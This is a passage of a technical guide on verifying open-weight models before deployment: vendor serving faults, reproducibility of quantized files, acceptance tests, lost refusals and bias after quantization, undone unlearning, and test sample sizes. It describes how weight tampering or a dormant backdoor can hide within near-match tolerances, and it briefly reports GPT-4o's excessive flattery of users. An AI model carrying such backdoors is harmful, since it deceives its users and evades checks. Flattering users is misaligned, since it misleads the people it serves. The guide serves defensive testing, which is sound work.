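"Both" is the number of requests for which both services called a tool, and the other two terms are the numbers of requests for which only one did. A separate measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format.

SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an automated summary of Moonshot's repository, lists similarity scores of 99.26% for Moonshot's own faster service, 92.87% for NovitaAI, 89.39% for Groq, 88.83% for Fireworks, 70.49% for Nebius, 49.12% for Chutes and 48.93% for AtlasCloud. These second-hand figures are more useful for seeing how widely vendors differed than for judging any vendor's quality today.

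vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such failure to its causes. vLLM is widely used software for serving models. In the verifier's 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The same model on vLLM attempted only 248, and 218 were valid.

The engineer who investigated built each prompt separately with the model's own template and sent it to vLLM as finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the main fault had to be in how vLLM assembled the prompt. There turned out to be three problems:

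1. The prompt stopped after the user's message, without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker only if the software turns on a certain setting. Kimi's tokenizer accepted the setting but didn't declare it by name, and vLLM discards undeclared settings for security reasons.
2. When an earlier message had no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template expected plain text, so it copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
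3. vLLM's parser required tool calls to have identifiers in one exact format. If the conversation contained identifiers from another system, the model sometimes imitated them, and vLLM then threw away a usable call. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old identifiers first.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold. vLLM's results table gives 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, or 76%, while its text gives 971. The table's "overall success rate" of 99.925% is only the share of requests that finished without a technical error. Many of the remaining invalid calls were for tools that the user's request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can produce, and vLLM did not yet have that safeguard.

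Similar faults occurred with Kimi K2.5, a later version of the model. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that an empty reasoning field in the conversation history put the word "none" into the prompt. It also reports that Fireworks' servers, when overloaded on launch day, returned empty answers marked as successful, so customers' software didn't retry the requests.

### Checking a hosted model

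Moonshot AI has since widened its checks. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, traces many of the poor scores that users had reported for an earlier model to wrong sampling settings. The new verifier first checks whether a vendor applies the required settings, then tests image input, mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test requires very long answers because some faults, including quantization damage, don't show up in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, but the first image test takes only five minutes.

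Few builders will do this themselves, but some independent results are available. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, began comparing online services with a reference, its own installation of the official weights. On a tool-calling test, some services for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. For GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on a hard science test. Most services for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

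Results can also change quickly. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, discusses an earlier comparison by the same company, in which gpt-oss-120b scored from 36.7% to 93.3% on a mathematics competition. The model scored 80% on Microsoft's Azure service because an old version of vLLM ignored the requested amount of reasoning. Microsoft fixed this within days, and the score rose to 93.3%.

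A vendor can run a model correctly and still score low because some requests fail. The research organization Epoch AI tested several open models on difficult science questions through different vendors. The Decoder read the scores for GLM-4.6 off Epoch's chart as around 80% with some vendors and below 40% with others. But Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, and several vendors had refused requests because of traffic limits. A builder who compares vendors should therefore count errors, cut-off answers and wrong answers separately.

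### Why most quantized files can't be rebuilt

Patodiya rebuilt Ollama's files by correctly guessing that they were made with an ordinary recipe and build. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how often publishers record enough for someone to repeat a conversion without guessing. They checked one file from each of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, except for two that had no weights.

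Rebuilding a file exactly requires the full-precision weights, the recipe, any importance matrix, the non-weight parts of the file, and the build environment (the quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor). None of the 198 files came with a record of all this, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment. Nineteen model cards named the llama.cpp version. For up to 148 files, the weights and any importance matrix were available, so only the record of the build environment was missing.

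The environment matters because processors can round the same calculation differently. Many can calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 gives 0.0053 if rounded only at the end, but 0.01 if the product is first rounded from 1.3653 to 1.37. Real software keeps more digits, but when two scales fit a block almost equally well, a tiny difference can change which scale the quantizer selects and therefore the stored codes.

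Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, one 4-bit and one 8-bit from each of four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one 8-bit file and none of the 4-bit ones. They then added the right rounding behaviour and the exact format of every tensor, which they read from the published files. With these additions, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the published ones on ordinary PC processors. They could not reproduce the eighth, which came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its calculations to the processor it is compiled for.

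The importance matrix is another obstacle. For one model, Liu and Tsai recomputed it from the same weights and sample text. The recomputed values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.0055%, but using them changed 141 of the quantized file's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the matrix itself, not just name the sample text.

### How much tampering a near match could hide

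When untampered rebuilds of a file differ, anyone checking the file has to allow some mismatch. Liu and Tsai measured how much untampered 4-bit copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model differ from each other, then altered some copies by moving randomly chosen weights up or down by one rounding step. A threshold loose enough to accept every untampered copy also accepted copies with just under 0.2% of their weights altered, or about two million edits.

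A smaller change can have a larger effect if it is targeted. Liu and Tsai slightly altered the stored vector for a single word, keeping every edit below the threshold, and made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method failed on one of their three test sentences, but it shows that a near match is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a file.

To make exact checks possible, a publisher would have to release:

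- the full-precision file that went into the quantizer;
- the importance matrix, with its hash;
- the format of every tensor;
- the quantizer's version, the compiler and its floating-point settings, and the type of processor;
- the tokenizer, template and metadata, which are also part of the file.

The publisher would then sign a list of these inputs so that anyone could repeat the conversion and compare the result. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting, which forces separate rounding, made the two kinds of processor they tested produce identical files in all four formats compared. The setting made the model's predictions 0.06% worse, which is within chance, but llama.cpp had not made it the default by September 2026.

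Ollama's five broken files would still pass this check, as would a file with a dormant backdoor.

### A short acceptance test

Finding out whether a file works is much easier than rebuilding it. Patodiya's test takes about 30 seconds per file on one consumer graphics card, not counting the download. A builder can adapt it as follows:

1. Choose about 15 short tasks that healthy copies solve reliably. Patodiya drew them from the 39 HumanEval+ tasks that all 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved. Sets drawn at random from all 164 tasks would nearly always have flagged a healthy copy.
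2. Run the tasks on the new copy and on a high-precision sibling, such as the 8-bit or 16-bit version of the same model. Use the runtime and template that users will have, and turn off random sampling.
3. Pass the copy if it solves at least nine tasks. If it solves two or fewer while the sibling solves at least eight, it is almost certainly broken.
4. Give anything in between a longer test. Patodiya suggests rejecting files that solve fewer than 17 of the 164 tasks.
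5. If a copy fails, rebuild it with an importance matrix or use more bits, then test it again.

Looking at the results task by task can also reveal scoring errors. Patodiya's scoring program at first marked one task as failed for every file because its checks ran too slowly. Correcting this reduced the number of files flagged for a closer look from 50 to 39.

Patodiya tested 66 files that had passed the short test on 49 more tasks, and reran two of them on the full set. None was non-functional. However, only 56 of the 66 were a documented random sample. At 95% confidence, up to 22 of the 223 files that those 56 represent could still be non-functional.

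The test is meant to catch files that hardly work, and it often misses milder damage. If a copy has a 75% chance of solving each task and the tasks are independent, it will solve nine or more of 15 about 94% of the time. The 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed with 13, but it solved only 10 of the 49 further tasks, while a 4-bit copy solved 28. The tasks cover only Python, so a builder who plans to use the model for something else needs tasks from that use.

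Comparing a copy with its sibling is unreliable when the copies score low at every precision. The high-precision copies of deepseek-coder-1.3B did so badly that the comparison rated six of the 12 files healthy. The minimum of nine tasks flags all 12, but the longer test would still pass five of them. A builder can avoid this problem by also running the tasks on the original checkpoint in its developer's software or, for a fine-tuned model, in the library used for training. If the original does well and every converted copy does badly, the fault is probably in something the copies share, such as the tokenizer or the template. If the original also does badly, the tasks are probably too hard for the model, and the builder needs easier ones.

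## Check quantized copies for lost refusals and new bias

A working quantized copy can still lose some of the behaviour its developer trained into it, such as refusing dangerous requests. This can happen without tampering, because rounding slightly changes nearly every weight. Tests of general quality may miss the effect on safety.

### Good quality scores, fewer refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether good quality scores are enough to approve a quantized copy. It covers six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters at up to seven GGUF precisions, plus 11 four-bit copies made with GPTQ or AWQ. Both methods use sample text, called calibration text, to decide how to round the weights.

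Kadadekar found that seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost at least 10 points in refusals of harmful requests but no more than 2 points in quality. The quality measure in the table, BERTScore, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

| Copy | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −62 |
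| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −21 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −16 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12 |

Two GGUF copies, one at 3 bits and one at 2, also met the definition. No GGUF copy at Q4_K_M (a common 4-bit format) or above did, although one of the six Q4_K_M copies still failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. Nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies failed the same checks.

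The exact losses depend on how one counts refusals. When a language model judged the answers, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ, 51 for GPTQ and 8 for the 3-bit GGUF copies, so the flagged GGUF copy would fall below the 10-point limit. Kadadekar reports that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, didn't change the classifications, but no person checked the answers. The large AWQ and GPTQ losses are probably real, but the borderline GGUF cases are less certain.

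### New bias in multiple-choice answers

BBQ, a standard bias test, asks questions about people from different groups. Its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown". In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 of these questions, five times each at each of five precisions. They took the questions for which a model never chose the stereotyped answer at full precision, then counted how many of them each quantized copy gave the stereotyped answer to at least once.

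| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 28% |

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, gave some warning at 3 bits but was unreliable. It rose more for Qwen than for Mistral, even though Mistral developed new bias on about three times as large a share of questions.

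A question could seem to become biased by chance, because one stereotyped answer in five tries is enough to count it as biased. A model with a 5% chance of giving such an answer has a 77% chance of giving none in five tries and a 23% chance of giving at least one in the next five. But the 8-bit copies, which barely differ from the originals, showed this change on less than 1% of questions, so chance probably explains little of the 3-bit result.

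Some answers also improved. Questions that nearly always got a stereotyped answer at full precision got one only 71% of the time at 3 bits. But more answers got worse, and the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

### Bias in open-ended answers

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and found no such decline. Even at about one bit per weight, the model still answered about 97% of ambiguous BBQ questions correctly and refused about 98% of harmful requests. A larger model may tolerate rounding better. Ferrara also suggests that the model may have seen BBQ-style questions in training and learned how to answer them.

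The same model did much worse on open-ended requests in eight languages, where it could introduce a stereotype. The table shows how often two language-model judges found a stereotype in the answers.

| Judge | 4-bit copy | 2- to 3-bit copy | 1-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Whether quantization increased this bias depends on the judge. Qwen3-8B's figures nearly double, but it is from the same family as the model it judged. Claude's figures are much higher and roughly flat, but they start at 4 bits, so they can't be used to tell whether the full-precision model was less biased. Ferrara calls the increase provisional. On a second open-ended benchmark, both judges found more bias in the 2-bit copy than in the 4-bit one (23.0% against 13.5%, according to the independent judge). In a comparison of five model families,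 the changes between 8 and 2 bits were too small to distinguish from chance.

A builder can therefore be fairly confident that refusal and multiple-choice tests miss bias in open-ended answers, but not that quantization caused it.

### Larger losses outside English

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested three models with five quantization methods. Their English bias results were mixed. On StereoSet, which measures a preference for stereotyped sentences, every quantized copy of Qwen scored slightly better than the original, while most copies of Gemma and Llama scored slightly worse.

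The safety losses were clearer, especially in Korean and Arabic. This table gives the share of harmful requests that got safe answers, at full precision and after 4-bit GPTQ quantization.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 93% → 93% | 51% → 44% | 57% → 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% → 79% | 15% → 7% | 32% → 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% → 87% | 81% → 74% | 81% → 72% |

Testing only in English would not have shown any of the effect in Qwen. Two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed within 4 points of full precision in all three languages.

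A fall in safe answers can mean that the model produced more nonsense, not that it complied with more requests, because Al Hakim and colleagues counted nonsense as a separate, invalid category. The SmoothQuant method made Gemma produce only invalid or irrelevant text, but two automatic classifiers scored every answer as a successful attack. A builder should therefore run the short working test first and count refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately.

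### Why rounding might affect some behaviour more

Ferrara explains the uneven damage by how strongly a model prefers one continuation to another. Call this preference the margin, m. If rounding shifts it by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the chance that the model's choice flips is about

Φ(−m / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. Suppose σ is 1 at 4 bits and 2 at 3 bits. A choice with a margin of 6 almost never flips at 4 bits and flips about 0.1% of the time at 3. With a margin of 2, the chance rises from 2.3% to 16%. This fits the jump in new bias between 4 and 3 bits that Rath and Maliakkal found.

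Ferrara suggests that developers train refusals directly, which gives refusals wide margins, but rarely train models to avoid stereotypes in free text. Kadadekar's results suggest that refusals in some small models don't have wide margins.

Calibration text may make the problem worse. Ferrara argues that quantizers use ordinary chat and code, which contain no information about bias, to select which weights get more precision. A weight that matters mainly for avoiding stereotypes would then look unimportant. This is plausible, but Ferrara didn't test it by changing only the calibration text.

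The other studies offer only indirect evidence. Kadadekar found larger losses with AWQ and GPTQ, which need calibration text, than with the GGUF formats, most of which don't need it. But these methods also differ in other ways. Al Hakim and colleagues improved safety by using bias and safety examples to choose weights, but they also kept many more weights at full precision. Rath and Maliakkal didn't test the explanation. Experiments on removing knowledge from models, described next, show that simple rounding can do as much damage without any calibration text.

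### Small edits that disappear

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget particular content, such as private records or a copyrighted book. This is called unlearning. It usually changes the weights very little, to avoid harming the model's performance on other content, and rounding the weights can undo such small changes.

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how one unlearning run changed the weights of Llama 2 7B. About 83% of the weights stayed exactly the same. The average change over all weights was 0.00003, so the weights that changed moved by about 0.00017 on average.

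Consider a block of weights whose largest value is 0.048. A simple 4-bit format divides it into steps of 0.048/8 = 0.006, and an 8-bit format into steps of 0.048/128 = 0.000375. Suppose unlearning changes one weight from 0.01020 to 0.01037:

| Precision | Original rounds to | Edited weight rounds to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 8 bits | 0.010125 | 0.0105 |

The edit disappears at 4 bits but survives at 8. For a weight at a random position between two rounding boundaries, the chance that a small edit crosses one is about

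edit / step.

That gives 0.00017/0.006 ≈ 3% at 4 bits and 0.00017/0.000375 ≈ 45% at 8 bits. The few weights that cross a boundary at 4 bits move by a full step, about 35 times the intended edit, so even those changes don't match the ones made in training.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit quantization restored much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. In one experiment, a model unlearned the Harry Potter novels. Its score for reproducing the text fell from 99.8 to 13.0, then rose to 75.6 in the 4-bit copy. The 8-bit copy scored 12.4. With unlearning methods also designed to preserve other knowledge, the model kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

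Much of the knowledge returned in both tests, but the measured size of the recovery depends on which copy of the original model is used for comparison. In the Harry Potter case, Zhang and colleagues counted 89% as recovered, because the original model's 4-bit copy scored only 85.3. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives lower figures for a similar test on news articles, about 13% at full precision and 54% at 4 bits. Those figures match a comparison with the full-precision original.

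On the news articles, Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results with AWQ and GPTQ as with simple rounding, so the damage occurred with or without calibration text.

Quantization doesn't generally erase fine-tuning. The original models were fine-tuned on the news articles and novels, and their 4-bit copies retained much of the content. These experiments tested only unlearning, but a builder who corrects a bias or repairs refusals with very small edits should still check that the correction survives quantization.

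### Making unlearning survive quantization

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, which uses a higher learning rate so that more edits cross a rounding boundary. To limit side effects, it changes only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted content.

Wang and colleagues also train only selected layers. During training, they round the most sensitive weights much as the quantizer will later, so the model has to forget the content despite the rounding. They argue that ordinary unlearning works only within a narrow range of weight values, and that quantization moves the weights out of that range.

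The table compares how well 4-bit models answer questions about the news articles, using one common unlearning method as the starting point.

| 4-bit model | Articles to forget (lower is better) | Articles to keep (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles to forget | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 33.0 | 38.9 |

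Both methods bring the score for the unwanted articles down to about that of a model never trained on them. They also remove some knowledge the developer wanted to keep, though the newer method removes less. The damage can be much greater. In one full-precision experiment on the Harry Potter novels, adding SURE cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

QUAIL instead penalizes a model if its outputs on the unwanted content stay too close to the original model's. The penalty improved the results very little, although Mishra and Mehreen claim that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits. The score for the articles to forget fell only from 49.5 without the penalty to 47.4 in the best setting.

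### Keeping refusals and reducing bias

Using more bits is the simplest remedy and has the best evidence. Kadadekar found that judged refusals changed by at most 2.7 points in GGUF copies at Q4_K_M and above. At 8 bits, new bias appeared on less than 1% of Rath and Maliakkal's questions. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and the extra memory is often available. An 8-bit copy still needs testing because a dormant backdoor can activate at that precision too.

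Another remedy is to keep the most important weights at full precision. Al Hakim and colleagues give each weight a score:

(S_bias − S_text) + (S_safety − S_chat).

Each S is the average squared gradient on a set of examples, which estimates how much the weight affects the model's results on them. The examples are stereotype tests, Wikipedia text, harmful requests and ordinary instructions. A high score means the weight matters more for bias and safety than for general ability.

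In their main test, they kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and used 4-bit AWQ for the rest. For Qwen, the share of safe answers in Korean rose from 80% with ordinary AWQ to 90%, compared with 81% at full precision. But the average size is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight,

which is larger than an 8-bit copy. Keeping only 20% of the weights would take 6.4 bits. In a test of that version on Llama, harmful answers on one benchmark fell to 6.7%, from 9.0% with ordinary AWQ, but accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 75.9% to 73.8%.

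One result doesn't fit the explanation. Llama's answers in Korean were safe 15% of the time at full precision, 10% with ordinary AWQ and 66% with the protected weights. Protecting weights should keep a copy close to the original, but this copy gave safe answers more than four times as often. Until someone explains this, the method's success on Llama is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere.

Safety-aware calibration would take refusals and bias into account when the quantizer rounds the model's weights. Sunghyun Wee and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025. Kadadekar and Rath and Maliakkal both cite it, but neither study measured its effect. A builder who makes a GPTQ or AWQ copy could try adding refusals and ambiguous questions to the calibration text, in each language that users speak. This is not an established fix, so the builder should compare the result with an ordinary quantized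 copy of the same size.

Turning reasoning on may reduce open-ended bias in models that can reason before they answer. It roughly halved the rate of bias in Ferrara's Qwen model, as scored by the Qwen judge, but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B.

### Compare the copies item by item

1. Prepare four sets of prompts: harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, ambiguous questions about people from different groups, and open-ended requests that leave room for a stereotype. Add tests for any content or bias that earlier training was meant to remove.
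2. Translate the prompts into every language the product serves, and have a fluent speaker check them. Ferrara translated prompts by machine, then translated them back to find large errors.
3. Run the same prompts on the full-precision and quantized copies, with the same template and settings. Run the full-precision copy twice to see how often its answers change by chance.
4. Score the answers blind, as in the matched-prompt test. If a language model does the scoring, it should come from a different family. Simple keyword searches are unreliable. For one Mistral copy, Kadadekar's keyword count and language-model judge differed by 65 percentage points on the refusal rate.
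5. Compare the answers to each prompt, not just the totals, and do this separately for each language.

Totals can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the full-precision copy refuses 160 of 200 harmful requests and the quantized copy refuses 150. Quantization may have removed 10 refusals and added none, or removed 40 and added 30. If b is the number removed and c the number added, a standard test for paired results (McNemar's test) uses

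(b − c)² / (b + c),

where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The value is 10 in the first case, which is good evidence of a real decline. In the second it is only 1.4, so the overall decline could be chance, but 70 answers changed. If far fewer changed between the two full-precision runs, quantization has altered the model's behaviour, and someone should read the 40 answers that are no longer refusals.

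If only the quantized copy fails, the builder can quantize with more bits or another method and rerun the tests. If the original model fails too, using more bits won't help. Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to only 15% of harmful requests in Korean before it was quantized, so a builder who serves Korean users would need to fix that with further training or choose a different base model.

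## Choose checks that fit the budget and the use

Few teams have the budget for every test described so far, and most don't need them all. A shop's chatbot and a program that screens job applicants may run on the same checkpoint, but an inherited bias would do far more harm in the screening program. The table ranks the main checks from quickest to slowest. The times are estimates for one engineer checking a model of about 8 billion parameters for the first time.

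| Check | Staff time (estimate) | Defect it can find |
|---|---|---|
| File checks | 1–2 hours | A misnamed or altered file, code that runs on loading, hidden instructions in the chat template |
| Acceptance test | 1 hour | A conversion that doesn't work |
| Backdoor scan | Half a day for self-feeding, 1–3 days for a scan of the weights | A backdoor with a fixed trigger and an obvious response |
| Confinement | 1 day | None, but it limits the harm a model can do through its tools |
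| Refusal comparison | 1 day | Refusals lost in quantization |
| Matched-prompt test | 1–2 days | Worse work for some kinds of user |
| Group-gap test | 2–5 days | More errors for some groups of people |
| Parent-attack test | 3–5 days | Attacks that an outsider can prepare on the public base model |

A small team should always run the file checks and the acceptance test. Together they take about three hours, and if either fails, the other results mean little. A quantized copy also needs the refusal comparison, and a model with tools or private data needs confinement. If the system helps make decisions about people, the team should run the group-gap test whatever the budget, or find another use for the model.

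Only a large organization can realistically train a set of clean reference models for a weight comparison, or run an agent through 300,000 actions to look for a one-in-100,000 behaviour. Another possible check is to have AI agents inspect the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that frontier AI agents can spot the abnormal weights. Someone still has to judge whether the flagged weights are harmful, and a small company may not have the staff to do that.

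### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open models on their own machines, which Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming what a file is before testing what it does. The reason, as quoted by Help Net Security, is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

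Checking the file's hash before running other tests also avoids wasted work. Test results apply only to the file that produced them, so a team that discovers a wrong hash after testing has to repeat the tests on the correct file.

The guidance lists 30 types of risk under five headings: bias, harmful content, cybersecurity, data protection, and how people and AI interact. A team can decide which tests to skip by writing down what could go wrong in its product under each heading. For instance, a chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times poses little cybersecurity risk, but it could still insult a customer. Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise say that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not only on whether the weights are open.

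They also recommend controls that a company can change quickly, such as input filters, request limits, and human oversight, because a new attack may spread faster than the company can retrain its model. After release, the company should watch for newly reported vulnerabilities and for changes to the repository that supplied the model.

### How many trials to run

If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

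(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

No failures in 300 trials therefore allow a true rate of up to about 1%. Comparing two models requires the formula for matched prompts. For a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, it gives

7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196,

or about 200 prompts per model.

| Goal | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Rule out a failure rate above 1% | 300 without a failure |
| Rule out a failure rate above 0.1% | 3,000 without a failure |
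| Detect a fall in refusals from 90% to 70% | 60 per model |
| Detect a fall in refusals from 90% to 80% | 200 per model |
| Detect a fall in refusals from 90% to 85% | 680 per model |

The team should choose the number of trials before testing starts. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%, and a team that planned to allow for one failure would need 474 trials to rule out a rate above 1%. If the team instead ran another 300 trials and reported only those, it would hide the failure.

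Trying several copies until one passes causes a similar problem. With 200 prompts per model, the test misses a fall from 90% to 80% about one time in five. If a team tries three copies that all have this fall, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%,

assuming that the misses are independent. The team should therefore test the copy it chooses on new prompts.

### A plan for a small company

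Suppose an Irish company sells furniture online and wants a model to answer its customers. Its engineer removes names and addresses from 20,000 past conversations, then uses them to train a LoRA adapter on an 8-billion-parameter open model, in the full-precision version released by its developer. To save memory, the company plans to serve the adapter with a volunteer's 4-bit GGUF copy of the model. The assistant will look up orders and propose refunds.

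Before running the model for the first time, the engineer blocks outbound connections, restricts the model's tools, and writes down the stopping rules. The lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, and an employee must approve each refund. The results below are invented.

| Step | Stop if | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. File checks | The parent is unknown or the template contains an unexplained condition | Known parent, matching template, no signature | Continue, and record the file's integrity as an open risk |
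| 2. Acceptance test | The copy solves fewer than 9 of 15 tasks | 13 solved; the 8-bit sibling solves 15 | Continue |
| 3. Self-feeding, with and without the adapter | A string from the answers changes replies to unrelated questions | No such string | Continue |
| 4. Refusal comparison, 200 requests | Refusals fall significantly | 184 at full precision, 163 in the 4-bit copy | Reject the copy |
| 5. Steps 1–4 on a new 8-bit copy, with new requests | Any of the same rules applies | 15 tasks solved, no suspicious string, 181 refusals at full precision and 179 at 8 bits | Continue |
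| 6. Attempts to get another customer's details | The model reveals any | None in 300 | Continue |
| 7. Group-gap test on refunds | The gap between groups is significant | 11 and 14 wrong rejections out of 200 | Release |

The requests in step 4 are ones the assistant should refuse, such as a request for a forged receipt. The 4-bit copy lost 26 refusals and gained 5, so the paired test gives

(26 − 5)² / (26 + 5) ≈ 14.2,

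far above the 3.84 needed for significance. The engineer could investigate whether the cause was rounding, the volunteer's settings or tampering, but replacing the copy takes less work. Merging the adapter into the developer's weights and converting the result to 8 bits takes perhaps two hours (an estimate) and needs about 4 GB more memory than the 4-bit copy. It also removes the volunteer's unsigned file from the product.

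The new copy lost 7 refusals and gained 5, a net fall of 1 percentage point. The 95% range runs from a fall of about 4 points to a gain of about 2, so a 10-point fall is very unlikely.

Step 6 does not rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. If people made 500 such attempts a year, that rate would mean up to five leaks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take ten times as many trials, but the company has already done something more effective by keeping other customers' records out of the lookup tool's replies and the fine-tuning data.

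For step 7, the engineer sent each of 200 justified refund requests twice, once signed with a common Irish name and once with a common Nigerian one. The assistant rejected eight requests only under the Nigerian name and five only under the Irish name, a difference that could easily be chance. But the test exposed a weakness in the company's plan, which was that employees see the refunds the assistant proposes but not the requests it rejects. The company now also has them review a sample of the rejections.

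The company skips the parent-attack test. Someone who jailbreaks the assistant might get it to write something embarrassing, but couldn't get another customer's data from it, and an employee has to approve any refund. The company would run the test if the assistant could pay refunds itself.

On the same rough estimates, the whole plan takes about six working days, including the tests on the new copy.

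### What to keep on record

Ngo, who works at Microsoft, argues that AI components with poor documentation can hide risks such as poisoned weights or outdated software. The company's record should therefore let another engineer rebuild the product and repeat the tests. It includes:

- the commit identifier of the developer's release, and the hashes, settings and software versions behind the served copy;
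- the version of the fine-tuning data, and what the engineer removed from it;
- the prompts, stopping rule, result and date of every test, including the rejected copy's failure;
- anything nobody tested, in this case parent attacks and languages other than English;
- the person who decides on a retest, and the changes that require one.

A supplier to the US government would also record whether the model descends from DeepSeek.

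The record may also matter in a dispute. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, warns that those who host an open model themselves may have no provider that has agreed to cover claims over harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. It recommends human review, documentation and technical validation.

### Who should do the testing

If 10,000 builders each spent two days scanning the same base model, they would use 20,000 working days to learn roughly what they could all learn from one good scan. In the growth study described at the start, 52 base models accounted for about 80% of the fine-tuned models, so reuse is concentrated enough to make shared testing practical.

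Upstream developers, unlike anyone downstream, can also see the training data and leave parts of it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. They conclude from existing work that removing entire fields of science or engineering from the data produces fairly durable safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. Filtering therefore doesn't work for every kind of defect in a checkpoint.

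Testing before release matters more for open models because developers can't recall them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because people already have their own copies.

Developers can help builders by releasing their evaluation data with the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends. A builder could then run the same prompts on a quantized copy and compare the results with the developer's, without writing a test from scratch.

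Model hubs are well placed to check the copies that volunteers upload. At 30 seconds per file, Patodiya's acceptance test could cover all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in about ten days on one graphics card. Downloads would add to that time, and the largest files would take longer to test. NVIDIA already signs the models on its NGC hub and claims to be the first major hub to do so. Microsoft says it scans models on Azure AI Foundry for malware, backdoors and tampering, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, but the scans cover only prominent models, which excludes most volunteers' copies.

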